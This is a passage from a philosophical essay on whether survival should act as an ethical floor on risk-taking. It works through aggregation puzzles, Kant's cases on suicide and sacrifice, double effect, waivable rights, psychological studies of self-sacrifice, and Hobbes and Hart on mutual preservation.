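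A floor can avoid that question by covering everything a person does over a long period. Suppose she allows herself a total risk of 1% from the 1,000 most dangerous things she will do in her life. If she divides it equally, the limit for each act is about one in 100,000, which is roughly 5,000 times stricter than 5%. A single climb on the ridge would use up the whole 1%.

This calculation doesn't determine whether the budget should be 1% or 10%. If she sets it herself, she can raise it whenever she wants to go climbing. If her family or the government sets it, they need a reason that binds her, and the bridging step did not supply one.

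She also has to decide whether to count risks she has already survived. Imagine two healthy sisters of sixty, one a lifelong climber and the other someone who stayed at home. If past risks count, only the second sister may take up hang-gliding, although it is equally dangerous for both and the first sister's old climbs can no longer hurt her. If past risks don't count, each sister may take the full permitted risk again every day. A person who took a 5% risk of death each year would have only a 13% chance of being alive after forty years. To keep the total risk over those forty years to 5%, she would have to limit it to about one in 780 each year.

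### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, criticised moral rules that allow no exceptions by appealing to the way risks add up. In their example, as Tarsney retells it, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you should kill a murderer to save his victims, but that killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

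Suppose your limit is 5% and each skier has an independent 3% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either of them, but shooting both has a 5.91% chance of killing someone innocent. Jackson and Smith add that a very good shot could kill both with one bullet. That looks like a single act, and it is over the limit, so it seems you may kill both only if you use two bullets.

Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is all right whether or not you do the other, it should be all right to do both. A defender of limits can reply that the acts are not independent, because shooting one skier changes whether you may shoot the other. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any system of criminal justice. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, they would almost certainly punish an innocent person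 over millions of trials. And if each juror had to count only the risks from her own earlier verdicts, members of the same jury could need different standards of proof.

The first objection has less force against a survival floor because one person faces far fewer than millions of trials. The second closely parallels the case of the two sisters, who face the same danger but have different amounts of their budgets left.

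Another reply is to limit the risk to each possible victim. You may then shoot both skiers, because each has a 3% chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer points out that this fails when both risks fall on the same person. Under a survival floor the risks always fall on the same person, so the reply fails there too.

Tarsney's own reply is to judge each choice separately. In his view, shooting both skiers with one bullet still involves two choices, because you could have spared either of them. If you could only shoot both or neither, there would be a single choice, and the limit would forbid shooting them. You may therefore kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. The reply would be worse as a defence of a survival floor, because it would permit all 1,000 of the 0.1% risks, giving the agent a 63.2% chance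 of dying.

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, thinks the contradiction comes from an incomplete description of the decision. In his example, an official deciding whether to raise a speed limit wonders whether the public will drive carefully on weekdays and at weekends. The official may get one answer by considering weekdays and weekends separately and another by considering the whole week. Once the official settles which of these matters, only one answer remains. Applied to a survival floor, this means fixing the period first and then adding up every risk within it.

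Lee-Stronach also responds to the charge that any limit is arbitrary. He proposes the limit that would have the best expected results if people followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of their information and how quickly they have to decide. A surgeon and a mountain guide might then have different limits, neither chosen arbitrarily. But a limit based on expected results faces the same objection as the archer's habit of aiming high. If the climber has plenty of time and good information, and can see that breaking the rule would have better results, she needs another reason to follow it.

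### Taleb and the argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, offer what looks like a stronger case for a floor. They start from the gambler who loses everything and so cannot keep playing, a kind of loss they call ruin. Someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Yet if one such risk seems reasonable, so does the next. They add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

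Repeating a risk of ruin that stays the same size makes ruin almost certain eventually. A person who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death every day for forty years has a 77% chance of dying from it. But ruin is not inevitable if the risk shrinks fast enough. If a climber's first outing carries a 1% risk of death and she halves the risk each time as she learns, her total risk stays below 2% however often she goes out.

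The claim about infinite cost does not apply to an individual life. A woman who dies at forty loses a finite number of decades, because she was going to die eventually. Taleb and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They reserve their ban for harm that could spread through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity, and treat an individual's decision to "bet the farm" as generally a matter of preference. They answer the objection that the ban would stop people crossing the road by saying that pedestrians look before they cross, that every human life must end, and that one pedestrian's death does not spread to others.

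Taleb has taken a harder line elsewhere, calling "anything that hinders one's survival" irrational, according to Econlib's review of his book *Skin in the Game*. Yet the review also says he admires entrepreneurs and thinks people should take risks whose bad effects fall on themselves.

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb argues that nobody can judge a risk in isolation. Someone who rides a motorcycle, smokes, flies his own propeller plane and joins the mafia is almost certain to die early, even if each of these seems tolerable. Taleb suggests asking how much repeated exposure would shorten a life. If a woman who would otherwise live another forty years climbs the ridge at the start of each one, she can expect to live about 33. That loss does not mean she should stop, because the climbing would be worth it if it made each year a quarter better.

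Even without a floor, repetition also changes what a climber would choose. Suppose she plans forty outings, takes the same option each time and keeps what she gained on earlier outings even if she dies on a later one. If w is the worth of an outing and s is the chance of surviving it, the expected total is w × (s + s² + … + s⁴⁰).

| Option | Expected worth, one outing | Expected worth, forty outings | Chance of surviving all forty |
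|---|---|---|---|
| A: camp | 9.99 | 392 | 96.1% |
| B: ridge | 59.4 | 1,966 | 66.9% |
| C: face | 66 | 165 | almost none |

Although the face is the best option for a single outing, it is the worst for forty, and a climber who thinks about the whole series will avoid it simply because she would miss all the later outings if she died. If she also had to keep a 95% chance of surviving all forty, she could take the ridge only once and would spend the other thirty-nine outings in camp. Her expected total would fall from 1,966 to about 440.

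On her last outing she has no later ones to lose, so the face is again her best option, although a fixed floor would still exclude it. If the outings never ended, staying in camp every time would beat taking the ridge every time, by 9,990 to 5,940. This endless case is closer to the one that concerns Taleb and colleagues, who want whole systems to be as nearly immortal as possible.

For a mortal climber, avoiding ruin justifies a heavy penalty on death, whose size depends on how much she has left to lose. The penalty can act like a limit if there is a ceiling on what she could gain. Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach use standard expected utility theory to defend absolutism in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), and Lee-Stronach illustrates the ceiling with two charities. Saving a life is worth 10. Each extra headache cured is worth slightly less than the one before, and the total approaches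 10 but never reaches it, so no number of cured headaches is worth a life. But a tiny chance of saving a life does not outweigh everything else. A donation with a 1% chance of saving a life is worth 0.1, so curing enough headaches to be worth 5 is better.

Suppose, similarly, that nothing the climber could gain is worth more than 100, and that she counts death as a loss of 1,900. The best she can expect from an option with a risk p of death is 100 × (1 − p) − 1,900 × p, or 100 − 2,000p. If staying at home is safe and worth nothing, no gain can justify a risk above 5%. At 4.9% she needs a gain of almost 98, and at 5.1% even 100 is not enough. Just under the limit, then, only an exceptional gain is enough, which answers the earlier question of why such a risk could be acceptable when one just over the limit never is.

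But the limit changes with her circumstances. If staying at home is worth 50 to her, the limit falls to 2.5%. If staying at home means living with an untreated, painful disease, worth −100, the limit rises to 10%. The limit therefore still depends on weighing gains against losses, and it differs from person to person.

It also depends on the ceiling. Martin Smith objects that a ceiling values different people's wellbeing differently, since the millionth headache counts for less than the first. That may not matter when all the gains belong to one person, who could well get less out of her hundredth climb than her first. It is much harder to accept when the gains are other people's lives, because the tenth person in the path of an avalanche would count for less than the first.

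## Exceptions for self-sacrifice and chosen death

Any limit on the risk of death rules out some of the deaths that people most admire. A soldier who shields his comrades from a grenade has almost no chance of surviving, so he violates any floor strict enough to be useful. Few people would conclude that he did wrong. The obvious fix is to make an exception for him, but an exception broad enough to cover the soldier may also permit a climber to attempt an unclimbed mountain face, which the floor was meant to prevent.

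### Kant's hard cases

Kant faced a version of this problem, because he banned suicide without exception and yet admired people who die for others. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he followed the ban with some "casuistical questions", which ask how a duty applies to awkward cases, and he did not answer them there. They concern:

- Marcus Curtius, who in Roman legend gave his life to save the city
- a martyr who sacrifices himself for the good of humanity
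- Seneca, whom the emperor Nero unjustly condemned to death but allowed to end his own life first
- Frederick the Great of Prussia, who carried poison in wartime, presumably so that no captor could make him accept terms that would harm his state
- a man who felt the first signs of rabies and took his life so that he would not harm others in his madness
- anyone who accepts inoculation against smallpox, which endangers life in order to preserve it

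In the lectures excerpted in The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, Kant says that "life is not to be highly regarded for its own sake" and that anyone who can stay alive only by acting disgracefully should give up life instead. But he also thought that risking one's life for private purposes is "not only imprudent but base", so he would have disapproved of someone who risks death to climb a mountain.

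Some scholars take the open questions as a sign that Kant allowed exceptions. According to Stellino (2020), in *Immanuel Kant. The Moral Duty of Self-Preservation*, Margaret Battin and David James think Kant regarded Curtius's death as justified, and Dennis Cooley thinks he regarded the death of the man with rabies as a duty. Stellino sides with Yvonne Unna, who counts five questions by treating Curtius and the martyr as one. She found answers to four of them elsewhere in Kant's writings and in students' notes of his lectures, and all four were negative. One set of notes records Kant as saying that Curtius acted contrary to duty.

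Oggionni (2017), in *Kantische Antworten auf Kants kasuistische Fragen*, thinks this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kant did not write the lecture notes himself, and several of the supposed answers don't quite answer the question. For the man with rabies, the advice in the notes is to have himself tied up in good time and try a new treatment with oil, which leaves open what he should do if there is no alternative. Kant says only that he does not claim to defend the morality of the choice made by a condemned man in Seneca's position. Even so, Oggionni favours a strict reading of Kant's ethics overall.

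Schuessler, in *Kant, casuistry and casuistical questions*, replies that every interpretation is somewhat uncertain. He reads the questions about suicide as classroom exercises that test whether pupils understand that a strict duty has no exceptions, even in hard cases. Only Frederick's case has no recorded answer, and Schuessler points out that criticising the king in public would have been very risky.

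In *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, Ramsauer (2026) doubts that the questions are a test, since Kant scholars keep disagreeing about the answers. On Ramsauer's reading, Kant wanted people to notice what makes such cases difficult. In Frederick's case, the difficulty is whether, in expecting that he might give way under pressure, he was honestly admitting a weakness or giving up in advance on doing the right thing.

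The strict reading seems right about Curtius, whom the lecture notes explicitly condemn. It is less well supported on risking one's life. Ramsauer cites a handwritten note in which Kant rejects inoculation, on the ground that an expected advantage cannot outweigh the duty not to endanger one's life. But the same lecture notes allow soldiers, sailors and fishermen to risk their lives.

### Cases that need no exception

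Kant's ban concerns what people intend, whereas a survival floor concerns their chances, which makes three of his cases easier. In two of them, Seneca and the man with rabies were going to die very soon whatever they did. If the floor requires people to keep 95% of their best available chance of survival, it requires nothing of someone whose best chance is zero. Either man may still have acted badly, but the reason would have to be something other than the floor.

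Whether a survival floor requires or forbids inoculation can depend on the period it covers. In Kant's day, inoculation used live smallpox, which sometimes killed the recipient but was much less dangerous than catching the disease naturally. Suppose inoculation kills 2 people in 100, and smallpox eventually kills 10 in 100 of those who refuse it. Counting only these dangers, a floor of 95% survival over a lifetime requires inoculation. Over the next month, though, refusing is safer, and a 99% floor for that period would forbid inoculation.

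That leaves Curtius, the martyr, Frederick and the soldier. Two more cases are useful for testing an exception. One is a patient who refuses a treatment that would probably save her, because she cannot face going through it again. The other is the climber, who has a 40% chance of dying on the face and whom the floor should still exclude. To make room for the other cases, a floor could:

- exclude only deaths that the agent intends
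- bind the agent only until she waives it
- yield to strong enough reasons
- protect a larger unit, such as a nation, instead of the agent
- lapse when nothing the agent values remains

The table shows whether each version would permit the act.

| Case | Only intended deaths | Waivable | Yields to strong reasons | Larger unit | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtius | no | yes | if he had good evidence that it would save Rome | yes | no |
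| Martyr who does not seek death | yes | yes | if the cause is important enough | yes | no |
| Frederick | no | yes | if nothing else would protect the state | yes | no |
| Soldier | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Patient | yes | yes | if her own suffering counts | yes | only if she has no aims left |
| Climber | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

### Death foreseen but not intended

The doctrine of double effect, long part of Catholic moral theology, distinguishes harm that people intend from harm that they merely foresee. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent's plan would fail if she survived. If the grenade were a dud, the soldier would be delighted and his comrades would be just as safe. If Curtius had survived, the gods would not have received the sacrifice that was supposed to save Rome. Frederick's plan also depended on his death, since a captor could still put pressure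 on a living king. By this test, the patient does not intend her death if she hopes to recover without the treatment, but she does if she refuses it in order to die.

Kant divides the cases in much the same way. In a passage about the death of Jesus, he says that people may accept death at the hands of others when they could escape it only by betraying a duty, but that nobody may be the "author" of his own death. A martyr who refuses to renounce a cause can meet that condition. Schuessler thinks the soldier might too, because somebody else threw the grenade, though he calls the line between permitted sacrifice and forbidden suicide "razor thin".

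However, the distinction does not seem to depend on who created the danger. Stellino points out that Kant would hardly have excused someone who was weary of life and deliberately arranged for someone else to cause their death. Intention distinguishes these cases better, but it also raises a problem. The soldier needs his body to absorb the blast, and it is odd to say that he intends this but not the injury. A defender can reply that the soldier would gladly have used a steel plate instead.

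The bigger problem is that the climber doesn't intend to die either, and neither does a drunk driver. A floor that excludes only intended deaths no longer limits risk and becomes a version of Kant's ban. Traditional accounts of double effect avoid this by also requiring a serious enough reason for causing the foreseen harm. That requirement would rule out the climb, but only because the climber's reason is too weak. The condition about intention would only add a further restriction, which excludes Curtius however many Romans he could have saved.

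### A protection that people can waive

A survival floor that people can waive limits what others may do to them, but not what they may choose to do with their own lives. In the same way, the rule that nobody may enter my house without permission protects me but still lets me invite people in. Nobody may use the soldier as a shield against his will or expose the climber to a 40% risk without her consent, but both may take these risks themselves. Every act in the table is therefore permissible.

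Frances Kamm understands the right to life as one that a patient who decides to die can waive, releasing others from their duty not to kill him. Velleman (2015) objects in *Beyond Price* that this protects people's options without protecting the people themselves. He argues that options are worth protecting only for the sake of the person who has them, so the person must matter first.

Velleman develops the point using Stephen Darwall's account, on which something is good for a person if it would be rational to want it out of concern for that person. Relief from suffering therefore matters because the sufferer matters. Velleman concludes that ending someone's life merely for the benefits to that person is a mistake, like a miser making himself unhappy for the sake of money. Money is worth having only for the sake of happiness, just as benefits to a person are worth having only for the sake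 of that person.

Unlike money that makes a miser unhappy, a death that ends suffering achieves its purpose. Velleman replies that the miser's mistake lies in how he ranks money and happiness, and doesn't depend on money being a means. But concern for a person can be a reason to want her suffering to end, even if that means her death. People who have sat with a dying relative often feel this, and it isn't clear that they have ranked anything above the person.

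If Velleman's argument works, it restricts people's reasons for dying, not how much risk they take. He criticises a smoker who thinks the pleasure is worth an early death, but he has no such objection to the soldier, who isn't dying for his own benefit. Nor does he want the law to forbid smoking or mountaineering.

Another of his arguments concerns the effects of offering people a choice. The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin showed that an extra option can make someone worse off even if she always chooses well. A night cashier is safer if he cannot open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Similarly, an ill person ordinarily goes on living without anyone asking her why. Once a right to die gives her an official alternative, relatives who bear the costs of her care may start to see her survival as her own decision and expect her to justify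 it.

Suppose living on unquestioned is worth 10 to her, death counts as 0, and living on while feeling she must defend her existence is worth −2. She had 10 before anyone offered her the choice, but now she can have only 0 or −2. She may reasonably choose to die, although she would have been far better off if nobody had offered her the choice.

Velleman thinks some people are morally entitled to help in dying, and that anyone may refuse treatment, because nobody may treat them against their will. He argues against a general right to choose death. His argument is a good reason to worry about a floor that people can waive just by saying so, especially in a hospital or a care home. Its strength depends on how families and doctors behave, which examples about cashiers cannot settle. It has little bearing on the soldier, who has no time to feel pressure from his relatives.

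### Reasons strong enough to override the floor

Only the version of the floor that yields to strong reasons permits the soldier's choice and excludes the climber's. It has to specify which reasons count, because if any large enough gain counted, a sufficiently thrilling climb would qualify. The floor would then be no different from giving death a heavy weight against other considerations. The exception therefore has to rule out some kinds of gain, whatever their size.

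One possible exception to the floor would allow any act expected to save more lives than are lost. A soldier who dies to save five comrades would qualify, but a parent who dies to save one child would not, because one life is lost for one saved. A rule that permits the soldier's act and forbids the parent's is hard to defend, so the exception must also take account of what people owe to those close to them.

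The patient raises a different difficulty because her death saves nobody. If escaping her own suffering justifies an exception, the rule has to distinguish it from the climber's wish for a great day out. That is easy in extreme cases, but harder when a patient would survive treatment and lose her singing voice, which she cares about more than the climber cares about any mountain.

A strong reason for dying must also be a reason to prefer death to the alternatives. The advice that the man with rabies have himself tied up illustrates this, even if it doesn't settle the moral question. Frederick could have told his ministers to ignore anything he signed as a prisoner. If that would have protected Prussia, he didn't need the poison. Curtius's death presumably could not have saved anyone from a landslide. But because the floor concerns probabilities, we should apply it to the evidence he had,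 which a modern reader will think was poor.

Schuessler explains why Kant would have distrusted this approach. In the seventeenth century, theologians called casuists specialised in weighing reasons for and against particular acts. One of them, Antonino Diana, published a collection of about 20,000 cases, and the experts disagreed about nearly all of them. Schuessler thinks Kant wanted his strictest duties free of such disputes. However, casuists wrote about cases because they were difficult, so their disagreements show less about ordinary ones. We don't need an elaborate theory to see, for example, that five lives count for more than a view.

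A strong presumption against risking one's life remains, and it still excludes most of what the original floor excluded. It also leaves the soldier free to stay where he is. Kant thought a higher duty could require people to give up their lives, but lifting a ban on an act does not by itself make it a duty.

### The survival of something larger

The floor could instead protect the state, since Curtius and Frederick were both willing to die for one. It would then permit everything in the table, because Rome can survive the loss of a Curtius or a climber, and would restrict only individuals the state could not do without.

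A survival floor for a group can also require deaths. Suppose a garrison has a 90% chance of surviving if everyone stays inside, and a 96% chance if one soldier leaves on an errand that will certainly kill him. A rule that the garrison's chance of survival must be at least 95% would require sending him, whether he volunteers or not. Preventing this would require some protection for each soldier individually, and the floor's defender would again have to say when a soldier may give that protection up.

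The dependence premise doesn't directly support a collective floor, because the garrison's survival doesn't preserve the dead soldier's ability to value things. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler offers an indirect connection. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that a collision will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He suspects that many of their activities would then seem pointless. Few people would look for a cure for cancer, for example, if nobody would be left to benefit by the time they found it.

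Scheffler also considers a world in which nobody dies early but nobody can have children, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. He expects much the same loss of purpose there. People can care about things while knowing they will die, but they might not be able to if they knew that nobody would come after them. He concludes that, in this respect, the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

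If Scheffler is right, much valuing has a precondition outside the valuer's own life. This precondition is less strict than being alive, because people in the doomed world would presumably still want painkillers and each other's company, while the dead value nothing. Scheffler is also guessing how people would react, and they might adapt better than he expects. Most importantly, his argument concerns humanity as a whole. People went on writing poems and bringing up children after the fall of Rome, so the argument gives no reason to treat the survival of any particular state as an ethical floor.

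### When nothing is left to value

If survival matters only because it lets people pursue what they value, the floor should presumably lapse when they no longer value anything. Bernard Williams's concept of categorical desires, those that can give a person a reason to go on living, can make this more precise. His essay "The Makropulos Case" discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 years old for some 300 years. She is bored and indifferent to everything, and refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thinks that she has run out of categorical desires, and that anyone who lived long enough would too.

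The rule has to specify categorical desires, because Elina may still have conditional ones, such as a preference for a soft bed over a hard one.

On either wording, the exception doesn't cover the soldier. He has friends, plans and perhaps a family, so the floor still applies to him. The rule would let people die if they no longer care about anything, but not for the sake of what they care about most. A categorical desire need not even favour survival, since the soldier may most want his comrades to live, whether or not he does.

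The rule would also be dangerous to apply. People in deep depression may sincerely believe that nothing will ever matter to them again, but many recover and find they were mistaken. The rule would therefore have to require good evidence that the loss of desire was permanent, and the person concerned is often badly placed to judge this.

Velleman instead thinks death can be justified when unbearable pain has taken over a person's life so completely that she can choose no aim except relief, and is falling apart as a person. She is losing her dignity, by which he means her worth as a rational being, not her independence or composure. Under the other rule, the survival floor might still apply to her, since she may badly want to see her grandchildren grow up.

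He accepts an awkward consequence of his view, that people who are still fully able to choose death usually ought not to, while those for whom it would be justified can no longer choose with a clear mind. He therefore doesn't want to base such decisions on a right of self-determination, but he insists that the patient must take part in them and that nobody should end a competent patient's life without consent.

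### What people say about self-sacrifice

Psychologists have studied judgements about self-sacrifice with versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one life to save them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a bystander who would not give up his own life to save five strangers may not sacrifice somebody else's. She thought morality does not require him to give up his own. Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser tested such intuitions and found that a surprisingly high proportion of people thought they should give up their lives to save a small number of strangers, and that religious commitment predicted who would say so.

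In *Dying and Killing for One's Group*, Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2010) asked whether people's ties to a group affect their answers. They showed Spanish volunteers two circles, one for the self and one for Spain, and classed those who placed the self completely inside the group as "fused" with it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People With "Fused" Identities Are Willing to Die for Their Social Group*, Swann describes fusion as a sense of sharing an essence with the group and of both giving it strength and drawing strength from it. More than 500 college students took part, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Would you give it up for the group* (2010).

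*Dying and Killing for One's Group* reports four studies. In the first, fused participants endorsed giving their own lives to save fellow Spaniards. In the next two, they endorsed doing the same for other Europeans but not for Americans. In the last, a fellow Spaniard was about to give his life in a way that would lead to the deaths of several terrorists, and fused participants endorsed pushing him aside and doing it themselves. One Spaniard would die in either case, so the number of lives at stake cannot explain their answer. They may have wanted to save him, or to make the sacrifice themselves.

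Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2014), in *Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, followed this with seven experiments in which participants could save five people from their own country. They report that most people see moral virtue in sacrificing oneself for others but that few endorse doing it. This seems to conflict with Huebner and Hauser's finding, but the questions and samples differed. Someone can think she should give up her life, or admire a person who does, and still admit that she wouldn't.

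Four later studies, with 1,418 participants in total, examined how people reach these judgements. In the pooled data, people who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which rewards checking one's first answer, were more inclined to accept sacrifices for the greater good, whether the life at stake was their own or somebody else's. The willingness to sacrifice oneself is therefore probably not just an impulse that disappears when people stop to think, though a correlation cannot show that thinking produces it.

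Outside the laboratory, people rarely go so far. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* notes that few people donate a spare kidney to save a stranger, and that most regard large sacrifices as good but not required. If this view is common, it fits a floor that permits self-sacrifice without requiring it, and counts against a collective floor that could allow the soldier to be sent out of the garrison against his will.

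Nobody in these experiments was in danger, so their answers to imaginary cases are weak evidence of what people would do, though better evidence of what they find acceptable. Many people admire acts that would be wrong under a floor without exceptions, and its defender needs a strong argument that all of these people are mistaken. But the answers also depend on things that ought not to matter. Fused Spaniards said they would die for Europeans but not for Americans, a distinction nobody would want in the exception.

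## Extending the floor to every agent

A rule that protected Spaniards and other Europeans but not Americans would obviously not be universal. But people can mean at least three things when they call a survival floor universal:

- Each agent has a reason to preserve its own life.
- Each agent has a reason to preserve everybody's life.
- Every moral code that people could actually live by protects survival.

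Someone who has a reason to preserve everybody's life has a reason to preserve her own, but the reverse doesn't follow. The mathematician's unfinished proof gives her a reason to stay alive, but it gives her neighbour a reason to keep her alive only if he cares about the proof or about her. A moral code can also protect survival in general while leaving out some of the people who live under it.

### Two people and one plank

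According to Lactantius's *The Divine Institutes*, Carneades, a sceptical philosopher who headed Plato's Academy in the second century BC, described a case in which self-preservation sets people against each other. A shipwrecked man finds that someone weaker has already seized a plank that can carry only one of them, and nobody will ever know what happens. Carneades argued that the man is wise but wicked if he pushes the other off, and just but foolish if he drowns instead. He concluded that justice, if it exists at all, is the greatest folly, because it serves other people's interests at the expense of one's own.

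Suppose both men follow a relative floor, which requires each to keep at least 95% of his own best available chance of survival. The stronger man has a 60% chance if he fights for the plank and none otherwise, so the floor requires him to start a fight. The weaker man has a 40% chance if he resists and none if he lets go, so the floor requires him to resist. Both men obey the rule, and they end up trying to drown each other. This is consistent, just as two boxers can each have a reason to win the same fight.

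If each man had as much reason to preserve the other's life as his own, neither would have a reason to fight. Whatever they do, only one of them can live, and they might lose the plank in a struggle. If that happened three times in ten, the expected number of survivors would fall from 1 to 0.7.

This shared reason doesn't settle who gets the plank. The Stoic philosopher Hecaton, whom Cicero quotes, thought it would be unjust for a wise man to take the plank from a fool. If two wise men reached it together, it should go to the one whose life was worth more, either for his own sake or for his country's. If their lives were worth the same, one should give way as though he had lost a draw. A draw gives each man a 50% chance, so a man who already had the plank and could safely keep it would halve his chance of survival by agreeing to one. If his own survival were his ethical floor, he could not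 agree.

John Locke wanted people to have both kinds of reason. In *State of Nature*, he writes that everyone has a duty to preserve himself and, "when his own preservation comes not in competition", to preserve the rest of mankind as far as he can. On the plank, each man's preservation competes with the other's, so neither has to save the other. It is less clear whether the stronger man may push the weaker one off. In the same sentence, Locke forbids taking anyone's life except to punish an offender, and the condition about competition could apply to that ban as well or only to the duty to help.

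Locke justifies the ban by arguing that God made us, so we belong to God and not to one another. Mack, in *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke*, calls this argument "strangely misdirected" because it makes murder a trespass against God and doesn't show that the victim had a right to live. He finds another argument in the same passage. Every person ought to pursue self-preservation, and everyone must somehow take account of this fact, so each person should avoid interfering when others pursue theirs. But someone could also take account of this fact by exploiting it, as a general might burn the fields after learning that the enemy needs grain.

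### Hobbes's route to peace

Thomas Hobbes accepted that self-preservation makes people enemies, but tried to show that it also gives them a reason to make peace. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he defines the right of nature as each person's liberty to use his own power to preserve his life, by whatever means he judges best. Other people have no duty to respect this right, which the man on the plank and the man trying to take the plank from him both have.

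Hobbes contrasts this liberty with a law of nature, a rule discovered by reason that forbids a person to do anything destructive of his own life. That is close to a survival floor, though Hobbes gives no risk threshold. His argument, which begins in the chapter before, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, goes roughly like this:

1. People are about equal in power. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others.
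2. When two people want something that they cannot both have, each therefore has some hope of getting it, and they become enemies.
3. Nobody can trust anybody else, so the most reasonable way to be safe is to strike first. People who only defended themselves would not last long.
4. The result is a war of everyone against everyone. It need not involve constant fighting, just as bad weather need not involve constant rain, but nobody can farm, trade or build with any confidence.
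5. Reason therefore tells each person to seek peace as long as there is hope of it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war.
6. Peace requires people to give up their right to everything and keep only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against them. Each person has a reason to do this only if the others do it too.
7. Promises are too weak to hold people to this, so they need a common power that can force everyone to comply.

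In a made-up example, two neighbours can each keep the peace or attack, and the table gives one neighbour's chance of surviving the year.

| | The other keeps the peace | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the peace | 95% | 40% |
| She attacks | 97% | 60% |

Attacking is safer for her whatever her neighbour does. If both maximise their own survival, both will attack, and each will have a 60% chance of surviving instead of the 95% they would have had if neither had attacked.

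A floor does better here because it lets her keep the peace with a neighbour she trusts. If she must keep only 95% of her best chance of survival, which is 97%, the floor is about 92%, and keeping the peace gives her 95%. But if she thinks he is more than about 14% likely to attack, keeping the peace falls below the floor and she has to attack first. Hobbes's common power changes these figures. If the authorities hang enough attackers to cut an attacker's chance of survival from 97% to 85%, even a survival maximiser will leave a peaceful neighbour alone.

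Hobbes's argument therefore gives people a reason to spare one another, but only as a way to secure their own safety. He thinks nobody has to give up the right to everything while others keep it, because that would leave him open to attack. There is no common power in the middle of the sea, so his argument gives the stronger man no reason to leave the weaker one on his plank. The argument also depends on people being dangerous to each other. An infant or a paralysed man cannot plot against anyone, and is safe only if someone else takes his side.

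The argument also depends on people putting survival first, which is not certain. Hobbes lists glory among the causes of war, along with competition and distrust, and says that people fight for it over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". A man who risks his life in a duel over a smile cares more about something else, at that moment, than about staying alive.

Hobbes thinks people keep part of their natural right even under a government. Nobody can give up the right to resist someone who is trying to kill him, because people give up rights only to get some good for themselves. A promise not to resist is therefore void. Hobbes thinks everybody knows this, since armed guards lead criminals to execution. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects* he adds that a subject may refuse an order to kill himself or to go without food or medicine.

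Yet Hobbes also says that a sovereign who executes an innocent subject does not wrong him, because the subject has authorised everything the sovereign does. The executioner and the struggling prisoner both act within their rights. Nobody can waive Hobbes's right to resist, but it places no restriction on anyone else, whereas even a protection that people can waive restricts others until they waive it.

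Hobbes also makes exceptions for war. A soldier may in many cases refuse to fight if he provides a good substitute, but when the defence of the state needs everyone who can help, everyone has to. Otherwise, he argues, there was no point in founding the state. This duty requires people to risk their lives for an institution whose purpose was to keep them alive. It is easier to defend as a rule they would all have accepted beforehand than as something each of them has reason to do during the battle.

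### Rules that any society needs

H. L. A. Hart's argument concerns moral and legal codes rather than individual reasons. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he starts from the fact that most people want to go on living most of the time. He treats this as a fact that could have been otherwise, not as a sign that human nature makes survival everyone's proper goal. But anyone who asks how people should live together has to assume that they want to live. Hart says the question is about arrangements for continued existence, not those of "a suicide club".

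He then lists five obvious truths about human beings and argues that, as long as they hold, any society needs certain rules to last.

| Truism | What it supports |
|---|---|
| People can easily hurt and kill each other | Restrictions on violence |
| They are roughly equal, and even the strongest have to sleep | A system of mutual restraint and compromise |
| They care about others, but not reliably | Rules of restraint, which angels would not need and devils would not keep |
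| Food, clothing and shelter are scarce | Some form of property and, once people divide up their work, rules for exchange and promises |
| They are often short-sighted or weak-willed | Punishments, so that those who obey willingly do not lose out to those who don't |

All of these could have been false. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and if people had such shells, one obvious reason for a rule against killing would disappear. If people could take food out of the air, as Hart says plants do, they would have less need of property.

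Hart insists that the truisms give people reasons for having the rules, and he distinguishes reasons from causes. Psychologists might discover that no society can maintain a system of laws unless it raises its infants in a certain way. That upbringing would then be a precondition of law, but not anybody's reason for obeying the law. So Hart's argument depends on people wanting to live and seeing that they won't live long without the rules, not on the claim that the dead can value nothing.

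This makes Hart's argument easier to defend than Rand's, but it also limits what the argument can establish. Someone planning a walking holiday can assume that the guests want to walk, but that gives a guest who has changed her mind no reason to walk. Similarly, Hart's assumption is reasonable in a discussion of how to live together, but it gives no reason to live to someone who doubts whether to go on living. The rules he derives also restrict only what people may do to each other, so a climber who attempts the unclimbed face breaks none of them.

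Hart doesn't claim that survival is the point of human life either. The older natural-law tradition treated it as only "the lowest stratum" of the human good. Aristotle added the cultivation of the intellect for its own sake, and Aquinas added the knowledge of God. Hart leaves these out because people disagree about them. Like Hobbes and David Hume, he settles for the aim that hardly anyone disputes, though a code that met his minimum could still be dreadful to live under.

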